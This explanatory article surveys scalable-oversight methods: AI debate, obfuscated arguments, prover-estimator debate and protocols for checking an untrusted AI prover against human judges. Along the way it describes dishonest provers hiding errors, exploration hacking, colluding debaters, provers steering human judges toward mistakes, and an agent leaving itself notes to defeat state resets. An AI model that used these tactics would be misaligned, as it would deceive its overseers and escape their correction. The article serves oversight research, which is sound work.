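The bank's list of 10,000 comparisons contained one false answer, about the branch manager's cousin, which random checks would probably have missed. Suppose the auditor shows the list to a second AI system that can predict the officer's answers as well as the first one can, and rewards it for finding a mistake. The second system flags the answer about the cousin, and the officer makes that one comparison, which exposes the lie in ten minutes.

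*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can settle.

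The idea of having two AIs debate comes partly from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against copies of itself. A novice can't tell whether one of its moves is good, but a second copy can show the best reply, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. In a debate, the AIs make statements instead of moves.

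A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists every other consideration, such as beaches and weather. If the first system then switches to Hawaii, it loses, because it has admitted that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

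### Why two opponents can reach PSPACE

Suppose the regulator counts the refusal as fair if every approved person's file contains a fact that satisfies the officer that the person was no worse a risk than the applicant. This can be a debate with two moves. The critic names an approved person, the prover (the bank's system) points to a fact in that person's file, and the officer judges it. The critic can win by naming someone whose file has no such fact, but if every file has one, the prover can always answer. So if both sides play as well as possible, the prover wins exactly when its claim that the refusal was fair is true.

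Longer debates match longer formulas of the kind that Shamir used:

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that ... the judge says yes to (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...)

The prover chooses the "there is" values and the critic chooses the "for every" values. Working backwards from the last move shows who wins. If the prover moves last, it needs one choice that makes the judge say yes. On the critic's turn just before that, the prover is sure to win only if it will have such a choice whatever the critic does.

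With no moves, the judge has to find the answer alone and can settle only problems in P. With one move, the prover can send a certificate, so the judge can settle problems in NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE but nothing beyond it, for the same reason that interactive proofs can't go further. Irving and colleagues write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

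Like debate, an interactive proof with one prover covers PSPACE, but it relies on polynomials, and that method fails when the computation consults a person. Debate works with any oracle, including a person. Chang and colleagues' weak proof system does too, but it picks at random which half of the computation to check, so it may almost never catch a lie. In a debate, the critic picks the half, and a critic that knows where the error is can choose the false half every time. The judge then checks the one remaining step, asking the officer at most one question.

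### From a long contract to one sentence

The same method can settle a dispute about a document that the judge has no time to read. Suppose a loan contract has 1,024 sentences, and the question is how many of them let the bank charge a fee. Deciding whether any one sentence does so takes legal judgement. The true answer is four (sentences 100, 400, 700 and 850), but the prover says three.

The judge asks the prover to divide its count between the two halves of the contract. The prover says that there are two such sentences in the first half and one in the second. The critic, which has read the whole contract, disputes the second half, and the debate continues there:

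| Disputed part | Prover's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1–1,024 | 3 | 4 |
| Sentences 513–1,024 | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences 769–1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentences 769–896 | 0 | 1 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Sentence 850 | 0 | 1 |

After ten halvings, the prover has to claim that sentence 850 doesn't allow a fee. The judge reads it and sees that it does. The prover could have divided its false count differently, but the two parts have to add up to three, so at least one of them would always be wrong. If the prover had said four and counted honestly, the critic could have disputed any half and still ended at a sentence the prover had described correctly.

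The judge has done ten additions and read one sentence, but this works only if the judge sees the real sentence 850. Irving and colleagues point out that debate is useless if the debaters can lie about the text they reveal, just as nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

### Limiting the honest side's work

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so the honest debater, like the prover in Shamir's protocol, may have far too much work to do.

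In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore require that the honest side can win with little more work than the computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also want the number of human judgements to stay the same however long the computation is. For a computation with T steps and S cells of memory, whose questions to a person have length l, they prove the following bounds, each up to a constant factor.

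| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent human answers | T log T | S log T | A constant number |
| Consistent answers, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | A constant number |
| Variable answers, with cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Cross-examination lets the parties question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this can be as simple as asking the same model again after removing the earlier messages from its context.

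In the second setting, the prover writes out every step of the computation, and the critic names one step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, there must be a first step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, so there is always a wrong step for an honest critic to name. This is how the second AI system exposed the error in the answer about the cousin.

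The table covers only the human judgements that the judge asks for. The debaters don't question anyone, because they use what they have learned to predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running many such debates to train the systems. When people later use the trained system, the critic still looks for flaws, and people trust the answer if the critic finds none.

### People who don't always give the same answer

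A real loan officer may say yes to a file on Monday and no on Friday. The third setting therefore treats each human answer as random, with its own probability. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because it has a flaw. The prover must state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a number of people and checks whether about three-quarters agree.

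Random answers give the prover a new way to cheat. It could choose every "random" outcome so that each looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. To prevent this, each side picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, which decides the outcome. This fraction is uniformly random if at least one side picked its number uniformly at random.

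Small errors in the probabilities can also add up. The theorem therefore depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the final verdict is to these errors. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the verdict's probability must change by less than Kδ. Under this condition, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repetition can widen the gap.

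The fairness rule in the loan example is very sensitive, because a single "no" among 10,000 answers makes the refusal unfair. The verdict is always "fair" if the officer would say yes every time, but it is "unfair" 63% of the time if he says no once in 10,000 comparisons on average. K is then over 6,000, and K² is about 40 million, far more than the 10,000 comparisons that the debate was supposed to avoid. A rule that required only 90% of the answers to be yes would be much less sensitive, with a K of about 10 if the officer says yes to each comparison with probability 99%.

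Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With the constants in the written protocol, a dispute needs about 20 million human answers when K is 1. Those constants make the proof work but are probably a poor guide to what a practical version would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised this theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

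These protocols require the prover to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even if a version that another AI could check is quite short. A debate that goes into detail only on disputed points, as in the contract example, would avoid this problem, but only if the critic knows where to look.

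### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the critic doesn't know where an argument fails. They had tested debates with people as debaters and judges. According to the summary in BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no solution. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

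For example, suppose the prover claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, so both systems can detect that the claim is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

The prover now divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The critic has to dispute one claim and can only guess which is false. If it guesses right, the prover divides that range into ten again. It takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can test by division, so the critic's chance of exposing the lie is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

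A critic can insist that there is a flaw somewhere in an argument even when the claim is true. If the judge dismisses such objections, a prover can win with a lie, but if the judge accepts them, any critic can defeat a true argument.

Equal capability doesn't help, because neither system can find the factor. The prover can lie without knowing where its argument fails, but the critic has to know where it fails to refute it. UK AISI expects on theoretical grounds that debate and similar methods won't produce even approximately honest systems unless somebody solves this problem.

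Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by requiring the prover to write out the whole argument. The prover would have to list about 10³⁰⁰ divisions, which it can't do. But the same requirement excludes many true claims that a prover could have defended with a short argument.

### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that makes the critic's task easier. The protocol first appeared in 2025, but its main theorem contained an error that three of the current co-authors found and corrected.

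The prover still divides its claim into subclaims, but the second system, now called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of identifying a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, it earns a larger reward the further the probability was from the truth. In earlier rounds, it can also earn a reward by showing that the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its previous ones.

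In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of being the only one that contains a factor, so every "no factor here" claim gets a probability of 90%. The prover can pick a range and dispute the 90% as too low. It will usually be right, but the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides this range into ten, the estimator gives the claim for each part a probability of 99%, which is usually off by only one point. The prover can't gain much unless it has information that the estimator lacks.

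Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can barely tell from the truth, and that this estimator needs only moderately more computing power. However, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The proof doesn't show how to build the estimator, because it corrects the probabilities step by step wherever the prover could tell them from the truth, which requires already knowing the truth. In practice, training would have to find a good estimator.

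### Which arguments are stable enough

An honest prover has a harder time under these rules. Suppose its argument needs ten subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest estimator could give each a 90% probability and declare the conclusion false. The prover would then earn no more by proving one of the subclaims than a dishonest prover earns in the factoring example. To tell the two cases apart, the protocol needs arguments that depend less heavily on each subclaim.

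Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ. Suppose the answers to the subclaims change at random, each with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose eight out of twelve studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. Overturning any two of the eight leaves only six, which is not a majority. If we choose the two at random, each supporting study has a one in four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If all twelve studies supported the drug and we concluded that they all did, overturning any one would change the conclusion. Choosing that one at random would give each study a one in twelve chance of being overturned, so ρ would be 12.

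With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable at every level. A prover that often gives wrong answers earns less on average against a good enough estimator. With five levels, the honest prover's minimum expected reward is about 1 in 4,000 when ρ is 4 and about 1 in 3 million when ρ is 12. As this reward shrinks, training needs more debates and a more accurate estimator to favour honesty.

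If an argument isn't stable, the honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. The protocol is therefore more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as it often does in science and law. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, since one wrong step can ruin them, but a prover could submit the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean. Other arguments have both stable and unstable parts, and UK AISI thinks most real computations have at least one unstable point. For example, if a debater restates the question wrongly before presenting any evidence, all the evidence is irrelevant.

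The fairness claim about the 10,000 approved applicants is unstable, because a single worse risk makes it false. Treated as one step, it has a ρ of 10,000. Splitting the list into pairs reduces ρ to 2 but takes 14 levels, and 2¹⁴ is over 16,000. The regulator could use a more stable rule, such as allowing up to 5% of approved applicants to be worse risks, which would bring ρ down to about 20. But the bank could then approve the manager's cousin and still pass. Any claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a program contains no back door, has this difficulty, and such claims are often the ones that matter most for safety.

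The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, unlike that of an interactive proof. UK AISI warns that learning theory normally treats the remaining errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced system might control them strategically.

### Equal debaters and a reliable judge

If one debater is much more capable than the other, it may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues solve this by using the same model on both sides. But two copies of a model have the same blind spots. If the model has wrongly learned that self-employed people rarely repay loans, neither copy will challenge the error.

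Even equally capable debaters may not stay good at finding lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them can start lying again and win for a while. A system might also avoid trying certain strategies during training so that the training can't change it (researchers call this exploration hacking). The theorems about debate describe optimal play, so someone still has to show that training produced systems that play that way.

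The theorems also require one side to argue for the truth, but the rules don't force either side to do so, because they reward convincing the judge. If the judge firmly believes something false, both systems may do best by agreeing with that belief, so the judge will hear no objection. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly. An auditor who suspects the two systems are colluding needs a protocol that doesn't rely on an honest opponent.

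In the doubly-efficient protocols, human answers are correct by definition, apart from random variation. But real people make systematic mistakes, and debate can make these more damaging because the outcome may depend on one final question. If a judge is wrong about one sentence in 1,000, this would hardly matter to an auditor who chose sentences at random, but a lying debater can try to steer the dispute towards the sentence that the judge will misread.

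UK AISI has proposed assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on that fraction could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. This is still an open problem.

### When the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

Most of this theory assumes that the debaters can already predict the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn to do so from the judge's verdicts. In each round, one system proposes an answer to a new question, the two systems argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The systems never see the true answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

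The choice of reward for the critic strongly affects how often the proposer gives wrong answers. Suppose we score a critic by how many debates it loses in the worst case. The proposer might have an unbeatable argument every time, so every critic has the same worst-case score, even one that never makes a serious objection. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, a proposer facing such a critic has a one in four chance of settling on a wrong answer forever. If the score instead counts only the losses the critic could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

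Another example compares opposed debaters with cooperating ones. Suppose one question is asked repeatedly, and the judge answers it correctly whatever the debaters say. Every other question is new, and its true answer is no. Both debaters know the answer, but the judge accepts only one of two possible defences of it, and nobody can predict which.

Cooperating systems make at most one mistake here. They answer no to every new question, and they learn the answer to the recurring one from the judge's first verdict. An opposed proposer may lose half of its debates whatever it does, because it can't predict the right defence. A proposer that keeps guessing at random on the recurring question does no worse by this standard, so it counts as optimal. If that question comes up every time, the guessing proposer is wrong in half of the rounds.

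Lechner and colleagues describe learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases, but their proof shows only that rewarding debaters for winning doesn't guarantee that they learn. A proposer that remembered the judge's verdict would meet the same standard and make only one mistake. Cooperation also requires both systems to aim for the right answer, which an auditor can't assume about a system she doesn't trust. It may be a good way to teach a system that does have this aim, but it can't replace a critic when the auditor needs to check a claim.

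The result about wrong verdicts applies even to cooperating systems. Suppose there are 400 possible arguments, and exactly one of them will make the judge say yes if the true answer is yes, but none will if it is no. The systems can try two arguments per debate, so they need 200 debates to try them all. Until then they can only guess the answer, and they get it wrong about 100 times.

Now suppose that the judge may wrongly say no up to ten times. The systems can't rule out an argument until they have tried it eleven times, which takes 2,200 debates and leads to about 1,100 wrong answers. In general, Lechner and colleagues show that for every d there is a learning problem that can be learned with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but requires on the order of dk mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. They also prove that cooperating systems can always keep their average number of mistakes to 16dk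 or fewer. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a term that grows with √k.

This is a worst case, since the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. But an error rate that looks harmless in a human judge could make a trained debater much less accurate than the judge.

### Knowledge instead of computing power

Lechner and colleagues also question the assumption that an advanced AI system's main advantage is computing power. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held conjecture that a standard computer, or at least a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If it is true, even a superhuman AI is very unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system seems to do so, it has probably learned what typical cases look like. Their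 example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

DEBATE = PSPACE remains true on this view, but it describes debates between players that nobody can build. Doubly-efficient debate is more realistic because its honest side does a feasible amount of work. It still assumes the prover can write out its reasons in steps a person could check.

A model may learn to make correct predictions without having any chain of reasoning that a person could follow. For example, after seeing ten million past loans, it might correctly predict that an applicant will default. A critic trained on the same loans could agree or disagree, but neither system could settle the matter by pointing to a sentence in the applicant's file. Even with unlimited time to think, the loan officer might not know whether the prediction was right, because he hasn't seen those loans. To test it, the auditor would need data on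 how similar borrowers had repaid.

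## Can one untrusted prover be checked without an honest opponent?

Debate protects the auditor only if one of the two systems argues for the truth, and she may not have a system she trusts to do that. If she relies on a single prover, she is limited by a theorem that no succinct argument can cover every computation that consults an oracle. The hard cases are computations in which one false answer from the oracle can change the result. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues therefore studied computations that can tolerate some false answers.

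Suppose the regulator counts the refusal as fair if at most 5% of the 10,000 people the bank approved were worse risks than the applicant, but 9% were. The officer would say no about 900 people. To make the refusal look fair, the prover's list can show at most 500 noes, so the prover has to falsify at least 400 answers, or 4% of the list. If the auditor picks 74 entries at random and has the officer make those comparisons, she has a 95% chance of finding a false answer. The comparisons take the officer about 12 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for the whole list.

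A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To produce a false result, the prover must then give false answers to more than that fraction of the queries, so a number of spot checks proportional to 1/ε will probably catch a false answer, however long the computation is.

The auditor must also know that the prover fixed its list before she chose the entries to check, and that "fair" follows from the list. In the simplest version of the protocol, the prover commits to the list with a hash tree and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation gives the claimed result from the answers in the list. It then opens 2/ε entries that the auditor picks at random, and she checks them. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, her checks find no false answer with probability at most 14%, and repetition reduces this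 probability.

She could also sample comparisons without a prover. But she would need about 430 to tell a rate of 5% from one of 9%, with a 5% risk of error either way, because estimating a rate takes more data than finding one lie. The number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so a prover helps more when the margin ε is small.

The protocol doesn't test whether the computation is robust, so the auditor has to know beforehand that it is. If 5.1% of the approved people were worse risks, the prover would need only ten false answers to reach the 5% limit, and 74 checks would miss all of them 93% of the time. For a simple count, she can leave a margin by accepting only if the list shows at most 1% of worse risks. If the spot checks rule out more than 4% of false answers, the true share is at most 5%. But she would also reject a bank with a true share of 3%, which meets the rule.

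### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In some computations, the next question depends on an earlier answer. Some contractors work for one company all year, so suppose the officer first says whether each borrower is really self-employed. His answer determines which of two questions about risk comes next. When the prover opens an entry from the second stage, the officer can confirm the answer, but the auditor still doesn't know whether it was the right question to ask.

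In defining robustness, Chen and colleagues count a false first-stage answer once, even if it changes many later questions. A computation is robust only if its result stays the same after the officer answers those new questions truthfully. A computation in which thousands of questions depend on one early answer is therefore unlikely to be robust.

In the version with a hash tree, the prover uses Kilian's protocol to prove that every question on the list follows from the answers before it, so the auditor needs to check only the answers. Chen and colleagues use interactive proofs of proximity to get soundness against provers of any power. Like a PCP of proximity, such a proof guarantees rejection only if the text it covers is far from every valid one. The verifier doesn't have the text, so it asks the prover for the entries it needs and has the officer confirm the answers. If no question depends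 on an earlier answer, the verifier can check the questions with GKR. Otherwise it works backwards through the stages, using another proof of proximity for each.

A proof of proximity shows only that the prover's replies fit some list close to the true one. Many lists may be that close, and the prover could switch between them after seeing what the verifier asks. To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each stage at the start.

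A small example shows how a checksum fixes the list. The prover gives seven yes-or-no answers, of which at most one is false. It writes the positions of the yeses in binary and adds them without carrying. For yeses at positions 1, 3 and 4, the checksum is 001 + 011 + 100 = 110. Eight lists are possible, the true one and seven with a single false answer. Any two differ in one or two positions, which always gives them different checksums, so three bits are enough to identify one list. More computing power can't help the prover switch to another of these lists without changing the checksum, although it could help with a hash tree. For longer lists, Chen and colleagues use checksums from Reed–Solomon codes, whose length grows with the number of false answers the computation can tolerate.

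The table compares their protocols, leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of each question. The computation sends ℓ questions in d stages, its circuit has depth D, and its input has length n.

| Setting | Sound against | Questions the verifier asks the oracle | Verifier's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one stage | Every prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Robust, d stages | Every prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
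| Robust, any number of stages | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, no robustness needed | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | n |

When the oracle is a person, avoiding cryptography may be practical. For a million questions in one stage, a depth of 100 and an ε of 4%, the term εℓD is 4 million steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly even if the omitted factors multiply it by a thousand. Human answers are scarcer than computation, and the number needed increases only with the number of stages.

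### One question for the whole computation

The protocol in the last row of the table works even if a single answer decides the result, but it requires an oracle that can also answer at points like (5, 7).

Suppose the oracle's answers follow 1 − x₁x₂ modulo 101, and the computation queries the oracle at (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the true answers are 1 and 0. The prover finds a curve through both points, G(t) = (1, t − 1), which reaches (1, 0) at t = 1 and (1, 1) at t = 2. Along this curve the oracle's value is F(t) = 2 − t. The prover commits to G and F, then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation gives the claimed result if F supplies the answers.

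The verifier now draws a random t, say 50. The prover opens G(50) = (1, 49) and F(50) = −48, which is 53 modulo 101. The verifier asks the oracle about (1, 49) and also gets 53. If the prover had claimed that both answers were 1, it might have committed to F(t) = 1, which agrees with 2 − t only at t = 1. For a million questions, the polynomials have degree a million or more, but if the field has 2¹²⁸ elements, a false polynomial still almost never agrees with the true one at a random point.

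The commitments to G and F rely on the hardness of a lattice problem, so some of the doubts that cryptographers raised in late 2026 apply to them.

### Resetting the model before each question

An auditor who controls the machine running the prover does not need commitments. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues introduced rewindable interactive proofs, in which the verifier saves the prover's state and restores it before each question.

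Resets would stop the prover that passed Katz's tests by making up consistent bits. After a reset, the prover has no memory of the earlier addresses or its own answers, so its possible answers amount to a fixed table that nobody has written out. Questioning two separated provers has a similar effect, but the second prover may expose one false answer out of q only once in q attempts, a weakness that resets avoid.

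For a robust computation, the prover encodes the answers it claims the oracle gave, together with the output of every gate. An interactive oracle proof shows that what the prover sent is close to a valid encoding. The verifier then picks some of the claimed answers at random, recovers each one and its question from the encoding with the prover's help, and asks the oracle the same questions to check the claimed answers.

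The protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier needs to process the circuit only once. After that, its running time depends on the input and output lengths and on 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The computation has to be robust only on the given input, whereas Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input.

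Soundness fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, an AI agent that can write to another computer or post on a website could leave itself notes about earlier questions. So the auditor has to control everything the system can write to, as well as the model. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers. Guan and colleagues assume that saving and restoring take no time, but a large model's state may take time to copy, and the verifier restores it before every question.

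### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. They took the judge's design from an experiment in the original debate paper. The judge is a small classifier that receives only six nonzero pixels of an image, and it classifies 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly. The computation runs the judge on many random views of one image and outputs yes if the judge classifies more than half of them as a given digit, such as 5.

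They ran the protocol on 50 images, with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views of each. One image dropped out at the second-largest size and three at the largest because they didn't have enough different views. The table gives medians, with running times as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly.

| Judgements in the computation | Questions the verifier asked the judge | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
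|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 across all sizes because the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. If a false verdict requires 31% of the answers to be false, 77 random checks miss all of them with probability below 1 in 2 trillion. The whole protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This bound comes from the proof, since an error this small could not be measured by experiment.

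With fewer than about seven million judgements, the verifier would have finished sooner by evaluating the circuit itself. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because Guan and colleagues had computed the judge's answers in advance, so looking one up took a fraction of a nanosecond. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the number of questions would matter far more than the verifier's other work.

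This test doesn't show that real oversight tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues chose images for which a majority of the first 256 views gave the right digit and ε was at least 1/8. They also drew the views at random, whereas a debater would pick the pixels most likely to mislead the judge. For a plain majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many views itself, without a prover. A prover becomes necessary when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or uses them to choose later questions, and these circuits did neither.

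### Mistakes that the judges share

The choice of images also left out those on which the judge usually sees the wrong digit. Robustness makes it hard for a prover to misreport the judge's verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the judge sees a 3 in 80% of the views of a 5, for example, the verdict "3" is very robust, and the protocol would confirm it with the same tiny error probability.

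Chen and colleagues argue that a result that depends on a few human answers isn't very meaningful, since people make mistakes. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against independent errors. If nine loan officers are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only about once in 1,100 comparisons.

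But a majority vote doesn't make every rule robust. Under the original rule, which allows no worse risks, the verdict depends on the one answer about the branch manager's cousin. With nine officers, the prover has to falsify five of their nine answers about him. The list now has 90,000 entries, and the auditor would need to check about 40,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one of the five, compared with 9,500 without the vote. Making the claim robust takes a more lenient rule, such as the one that tolerates 5% of worse risks.

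Voting also doesn't help when the officers share a mistake. Suppose all nine learned from the same manual, which overstates the risk of lending to self-employed people. If 15% of the approved borrowers are self-employed, the majority may be wrong about all of them, but the verdict can tolerate only 4% wrong answers. The spot checks won't reveal this, because the prover has reported the officers' answers correctly.

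A capable prover may also be able to cause several officers to make the same mistake. If it writes the summaries they read, a misleading sentence that fools one officer may fool the other eight. It could test wordings on a model of the officers and use the most misleading ones where they matter most. The auditor can reduce this risk by giving the officers the original files instead of the prover's text, but then they have more to read.

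Honest mistakes reduce the amount of misreporting the verdict can withstand. If the verdict can withstand 4% false answers and the officers are wrong in 2% of cases, the auditor has to rule out misreporting above 2%. For the same confidence, she needs 149 spot checks instead of 74.

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. In their model, the verifier knows which computation it wants done and lacks only the resources to do it. The model doesn't cover tasks that nobody can break down into questions for a person, which Chen and colleagues list as a problem for future work.

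### Answers with signatures

If a claim depends on a single answer, the auditor can ask the oracle, here the loan officer, to sign every answer. Chiesa and colleagues worked out this approach in October 2026. The loan officer uses a secret key to sign each question together with his answer, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

This removes the oracle from the problem by replacing a claim about a person ("the officer would say yes about the cousin") with a claim about an ordinary computation ("this is a valid signature on that question and the answer yes"). The prover can therefore use a succinct argument, similar to Kilian's, to show that it has a signed answer to every question and that the result follows from those answers. The auditor doesn't have to ask the officer anything. If the officer said no about the cousin, the prover would have to break the signature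 scheme to forge his signature on a yes. The method works for every computation, robust or not, and needs no cryptography beyond collision-resistant hash functions.

Signatures make the auditor's work much easier, but the officer now has to make all 10,000 comparisons himself. In the protocols for robust computations, the prover can predict the officer's answers, and he makes only the comparisons that the auditor checks. Signatures suit oracles that can answer easily, such as a database, a laboratory instrument or a model running on trusted hardware. They could also suit judgements that people make anyway, such as a doctor's diagnoses, and later auditors could reuse the signed answers.

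The auditor has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. If the branch manager can use the officer's key, he can sign the false answer about his cousin. A signature also does not protect against a sincere but wrong answer.

### Keeping the file confidential

Sometimes the auditor shouldn't see the data behind a claim. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The answer depends on a physician's judgement of her medical records, which the employer has no right to read. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For ordinary computations, such proofs exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, and some systems that prove a model's output already use them to hide the model's weights.

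When a claim depends on an oracle, the prover cannot in general hide the underlying data, such as the molecule in the drug discovery example, from the verifier. Chiesa and colleagues' proof also rules out a much weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn a lot about the data but cannot recover all of it or find other data that would support the same claim.

Assuming robustness doesn't keep confidential information secret, because even a single spot check can reveal it. For example, an auditor who asks a laboratory whether a certain molecule binds to its target has already learned the molecule's structure. Debate doesn't keep the information secret either. If both debaters have the confidential file, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the honest debater has it, Chiesa and colleagues show that its opponent and the judge may still be able to recover the file, even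 if both follow the rules.

Signed answers make privacy possible because the verifier no longer has to query the oracle. The employee's AI system can prove that it has records and signed answers from the physician that support the conclusion, without revealing the records. The physician still sees the records, as she would in any examination. The impossibility result shows that no method without signatures can provide privacy for all computations, but it may still be possible for some.

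### When a person asks the questions

In these protocols, a program does the checking, and the officer's answers are correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who checks a claim by questioning one language model. Whether the claim is true does not depend on what she thinks, and she may make mistakes.

The claim stays fixed. In each round, the person chooses something to check, such as a premise or a step in the argument, and the model supplies the details. Every check that passes adds evidence. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. She can ask the model to clarify something, but its explanation doesn't count as evidence.

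Whoever applies the method must supply, for each round, a bound on how often a check can pass when the claim is false and a bound on how often the human checker carries it out incorrectly. With these bounds, Zhang and colleagues can limit the chance that the checker ever accepts a false claim, whatever the model says. The checker may base her questions on the conversation, but each round must use a standard check, such as one chosen at random from a list, with a probability fixed before the round begins.

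Some answers take far less work to check than to produce. If a model claims that the matrices A and B multiply to give C, a person can draw a column r of random 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half of the time, so five rounds, each with a new random r, miss the error at most 1 time in 32 if she calculates correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that, under their assumptions about how mental effort affects mistakes, five such checks met their targets for both kinds of error, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not.

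Another of their examples works less well. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule breaks any of its requirements. If it breaks one of 50, each random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem, so she needs 149 rounds for a 95% chance of catching it. She could check the whole list in a third of that time. Extra rounds also make her more likely to reject a true claim, because a single mistake by her or the model leads to a rejection. If each round goes right 98% of the time, a true claim has about a 90% chance of passing five rounds, but only about a 5% chance of passing 149.

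The reviewer's mistakes must also be rarer than the errors she is looking for. A reviewer who always misreads the one broken requirement may judge 98% of the requirements correctly, but she never finds the problem. If the model can influence how she reads that requirement, she can miss the problem even with a low average error rate.

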